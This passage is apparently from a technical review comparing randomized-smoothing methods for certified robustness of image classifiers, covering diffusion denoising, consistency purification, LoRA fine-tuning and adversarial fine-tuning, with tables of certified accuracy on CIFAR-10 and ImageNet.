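| ImageNet | Denoiser, queries only | 48 | 31 | 12 | 4 |

With full access to the pretrained classifier, the method nearly matched Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 but fell far behind it on ImageNet at large radii. It also needed a separate denoiser for each noise level.

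Salman and colleagues also applied the method to four commercial image recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to the models. The denoisers improved certified accuracy on all four. To limit the cost of the queries, the test used only 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each. At σ = 0.25 and the usual risk of error, 100 copies are too few to certify a radius above about 0.37.

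### One step of a diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a published diffusion model. Such a model learns to recover images from noisy versions of the form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise

The noise has standard deviation 1, and α_t is a known constant that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the time step t increases. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the method has to match the two kinds of noisy image.

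1. Find the matching time step. Dividing x_t by √α_t gives the original image plus noise of variance (1 − α_t)/α_t, so choose the t for which this equals σ². Diffusion models use colour values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so a noise level of 0.5 counts as 1 here and the matching α_t is 0.5.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the image and multiply the result by √α_t, which is 0.71 in this example.
3. Run the diffusion model once. It estimates the noise, and subtracting the estimate and undoing the scaling gives an estimate of the clean image.
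4. Classify this image with the pretrained classifier and count the answer as one vote.
5. Repeat for every noisy copy and compute the radius as usual, then halve it to return to colour values from 0 to 1.

A single diffusion model can denoise images at every noise level, and training on many levels also makes it better at each one. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and measured a fixed classifier's accuracy on images denoised at σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 60.1% when the diffusion model had trained on that noise level alone, 68.1% when it had trained on three levels, and 72.3% when it had trained on the full range.

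### Why one step can beat many

A diffusion model generates an image from pure noise in hundreds of small steps. Each step estimates the clean image, blends that estimate with the current noisy image, and adds a little fresh noise. This produces sharper images than a single step does.

For smoothing, the fresh noise is a disadvantage. The first step already has all the information about the original that the noisy copy contains, and each addition of noise destroys some of it. The model then replaces the lost information with plausible details, which may belong to another class. Carlini and colleagues show examples in which one step produces a blurry picture that the classifier still labels correctly, while many steps produce a realistic picture of something else.

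Taking many denoising steps does not by itself lower accuracy. Carlini and colleagues tried a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise and runs the diffusion model 35 times per image. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% for one classifier and from 50.8% to 54.0% for another. One step is therefore better than many random steps, but its main advantage over many deterministic steps is that it takes less compute.

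Methods with random steps can recover some accuracy by denoising each noisy copy several times and taking a majority vote. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. This is because extra votes help on images that a single run usually gets right and hurt on those it usually gets wrong. If one run is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, but if one run is right 30% of the time, the majority is right just 16% of the time.

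Methods that denoise in several steps are also slow. Lei and colleagues tested DensePure, which uses five denoising steps, on ImageNet. With one vote per noisy copy, it certified 57.0% of images at radius 0.5, less than the 61.0% for single-step denoising. With five votes it reached 64.6%, but certifying one image took 52 minutes instead of four.

### Results beside the trained methods

The next table compares the certified accuracy of single-step diffusion denoising with that of earlier methods on ImageNet. The figures are percentages from the original papers, each the best over several noise levels.

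| Radius | Gaussian | SmoothAdv | MACER | Denoised smoothing | Diffusion denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 56 | 57 | 33 | 71.1 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 45 | 43 | 14 | 54.3 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 38 | 31 | 6 | 38.1 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 28 | 25 | – | 29.5 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 20 | 14 | – | 13.1 |

Diffusion denoising leads by 14 points at radius 0.5, only matches SmoothAdv at 1.5, and falls behind at 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model generates content that was not in the original image. They also certified with fewer noise samples, which contributes to the weaker result at large radii. To certify a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1, CERTIFY allows about 100 wrong votes in 100,000, but only three in the 10,000 that they used on ImageNet.

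The trained methods used a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters, whereas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million and a classifier with 305 million. The classifier had also been pretrained on additional images. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures is 88.6%, so it could lose much more accuracy than the ResNet-50 and still match it.

The CIFAR-10 experiments separate the effect of additional data from that of the method. Carlini and colleagues tested a vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10. The diffusion model that denoised the input was also trained only on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned each classifier on denoised training images.

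| Method | Additional data | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | no | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 |
| MACER | no | 71 | 59 | 46 | 38 |
| SmoothAdv, unlabelled images | yes | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 |
| Diffusion, Wide-ResNet | no | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Diffusion, Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | no | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Diffusion, transformer | yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
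| Diffusion, transformer, fine-tuned | yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Without fine-tuning, the Wide-ResNet does worse than SmoothAdv at every radius. Fine-tuning adds six to ten points and, with no outside data, puts it ahead of SmoothAdv up to radius 0.75. The pretrained transformer helps at small radii, but after both classifiers are fine-tuned, the Wide-ResNet is slightly better at radii 0.75 and 1.0. Carlini and colleagues list a weaker SmoothAdv result with additional data (74.9% at radius 0.25), which makes their lead at that radius look larger than it is.

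Denoising moves much of the computation from training to certification. On an A100 GPU, the CIFAR-10 system with the transformer processed 825 noisy copies per second. At that speed, certifying the full test set with 100,000 copies per image takes about 14 days of GPU time for each noise level.

### Fine-tuning without a denoiser

Another way to use a pretrained model is to adapt it to noisy images directly. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, did this with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of additional ones. In LoRA, the variant that worked best for them, a layer that computes Wx becomes

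Wx + BAx

where W is frozen and A and B are thin matrices, here of rank 2. The training loss is the cross-entropy of ordinary Gaussian training. LoRA trained 81,000 parameters of an 87-million-parameter transformer. Each update still runs the noisy images through the whole network, so the saving in computation is much smaller than the parameter count suggests. Certification needs no denoiser, only one run of the transformer per noisy copy.

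Fu and Wang report certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 98.2% at σ = 0.25 and 94.6% at σ = 1, and claim to beat denoised smoothing by 20 points. But they compare accuracies that appear to be for radius 0 with other methods' accuracies at radii of 0.25 to 1.0. Even for radius 0, 94.6% is surprisingly high, since diffusion denoising with a similar transformer reached 49.5% at σ = 1. This may be because they added the noise after enlarging the 32 × 32 images to the transformer's usual 224 × 224. Each original pixel would then appear 49 times with independent noise, and averaging the copies would reduce the noise from σ = 1 to about 0.14. The certified radii would shrink by the same factor on the original scale.

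ImageNet pictures need no such enlargement, and LoRA's results on them are ordinary. It reached 61.1% at σ = 0.5 and 39.0% at σ = 1, close to the clean accuracies of 57% and 44% that Cohen and colleagues got by training a ResNet-50 on noise. Diffusion denoising reached 77.1% and 60.0% at radius 0 for the same noise levels. Fine-tuning a large transformer on noise takes little compute, but these results do not show that it can replace a good denoiser.

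### Consistency purification

A single denoising step returns roughly the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate the drawback in *Consistency Purification* with a dataset of two "images", the numbers −1 and 1. At a noise level of 1, a noisy value of 0.3 has a 65% probability of having come from 1 and a 35% probability of having come from −1, so the average is 0.29. Neither image is close to 0.29, and a classifier trained on clean data may handle it badly. The harm depends on the classifier, since one that only separates positive from negative numbers would still get it right.

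Their remedy is a consistency model, a network trained to reproduce in one step what a deterministic diffusion sampler does in many. In the example, it would return 1. The model may also return a realistic image of the wrong thing, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned it to keep its output perceptually similar to the original. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from each image. Fine-tuning on pixel differences instead brought no improvement.

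The fine-tuned model certified 79.4% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25 and 35.4% at radius 1.0, compared with 73.6% and 29.6% for single-step diffusion with the same classifier. Certification still takes one run of the denoiser and one of the classifier per noisy copy. The fine-tuning fits on one 24-gigabyte GPU, but it requires an existing consistency model. None was available for full-size ImageNet images, and Li and colleagues lacked the resources to train one.

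They also compared fine-tuning the denoiser with fine-tuning the classifier.

| Fine-tuned part | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77.2 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 33.2 |
| Denoiser | 79.4 | 62.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| Classifier | 79.8 | 63.4 | 44.2 | 35.2 |
| Both | 80.0 | 64.8 | 44.6 | 36.8 |

Doing both worked best at every radius. The additional gain is at most 1.6 points, which is within the sampling error for 500 images, although all four rows use the same classifier and dataset.

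### One network for denoising and classification

The representation consistency model (rRCM) of Lei and colleagues learns to match representations of an image across noise levels and needs no separate denoiser. With 10,000 noisy copies, their 90-million-parameter network certified an ImageNet image in 6 seconds, while diffusion denoising took 3 minutes 52 seconds.

Certification takes little compute, but only after a very long training run. On ImageNet, pre-training took 600,000 steps of 4,096 images each, or about 1,900 passes through the training set. Fine-tuning took another 150 passes for each noise level. By comparison, Gaussian training of a ResNet-50 took 90 passes in the MACER paper's timings.

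A deeper version of rRCM with 177 million parameters certified 64.0% of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 51.2% at 1.0, 40.0% at 1.5 and 32.6% at 2.0. Lei and colleagues reported a lead over diffusion denoising, but they compared against their own rerun of it, which used a classifier the same size as their smaller network. Carlini and colleagues' published system certified 7 points more than the deeper rRCM at radius 0.5 and 3 points more at 1.0, but 2 or 3 points less at 1.5 and 2.0. On CIFAR-10, rRCM certified 73.4% of images at radius 0.25 and 39.2% at 1.0.

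The fine-tuning stage uses a version of consistency regularization. Lei and colleagues found that a vision transformer was hard to train from scratch with this robust loss but converged smoothly after pre-training.

### Adversarial training behind the denoiser

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* tests more directly whether robust training still helps once a strong denoiser is in place. If the diffusion model estimates the noise ε as ε̂, the denoised image is

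x + σ(ε − ε̂)

so any error in the estimate remains in the picture, multiplied by the noise level. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the classifier random examples of such errors. The adversarial version looks for harmful ones:

1. Draw Gaussian noise, add it to a training image and denoise the result.
2. Compute how the classifier's loss changes with each noise value, through the denoiser, and move every value a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
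3. Denoise the image again with the altered noise and train the classifier on the result.

Like CAT-RS, this attack perturbs the noise in each copy separately. On ImageNet, it moves each noise value by 0.05 standard deviations. Training requires gradients through a 552-million-parameter diffusion model, but certification takes the same amount of computation as without the attack.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for the same diffusion model and an 87-million-parameter classifier.

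| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 23 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned on adversarial noise | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |

Fine-tuning on random noise adds 5 to 9 percentage points of certified accuracy, and the attack adds another 1 to 7. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, with a 110-layer residual network as the classifier, the attack raised certified accuracy from 57.0% to 62.8% at radius 0.5 and from 42.8% to 46.6% at radius 1.0. It made no difference at radius 0.25.

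The ImageNet test used only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of up to five points. The sample does not seem unusually easy, because the pretrained row is close to Carlini and colleagues' results at radius 1.0 and above. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* also reports an improvement from a different fine-tuning method, which excludes badly denoised images from training and beats Carlini and colleagues' result by 9.9 points at radius 2.0.

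### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

The adversarially fine-tuned classifier has the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet of the methods compared here at every radius from 0.5 to 3.0, with 74% at 0.5 and 29% at 3.0. Among tests on larger samples, Carlini and colleagues' 2022 result of 71.1% at radius 0.5 is higher than rRCM's 64.0%. On CIFAR-10, the best method depends on the radius. SmoothAdv with additional data is still competitive at 0.25, while adversarial fine-tuning behind a denoiser leads at 0.75 and 1.0.

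Some higher figures from 2026 are not certificates in the same sense, because they come from approximating the vote rather than sampling it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 (the sum of the sizes of the changes to colour values). The best method in its comparison that samples votes reaches 29.2%.

*LipNeXt* (2026) instead uses networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, and scales them to billions of parameters. Their certificates are deterministic and need no sampling. The paper argues that even a 0.1% risk of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. But when all copies agree, only twice as many are needed to reduce the risk from 0.1% to 0.0001% at the same radius. Smoothing's more serious disadvantage is that it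 needs thousands of runs per image.

### Do better pretrained models replace robust losses?

Pretrained models have replaced robust training as the main source of certified accuracy at small radii on ImageNet. At radius 0.5, a system with no robust training has a certified accuracy 14 percentage points higher than MACER's, though much of that lead probably comes from the size of its models and their training data.

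Robust training still improves pretrained models at large radii. A classifier that is excellent on clean images can still change its answer on the few noisy copies that the denoiser reconstructs badly, and certifying a large radius requires the same answer on almost every copy. Fine-tuning on denoised images reduces these errors, and choosing the worst noise during fine-tuning reduces them further. The evidence favours combining pretrained models with adversarial training or consistency regularization, but the comparisons above do not include MACER's loss behind a denoiser, so its value there is unknown.
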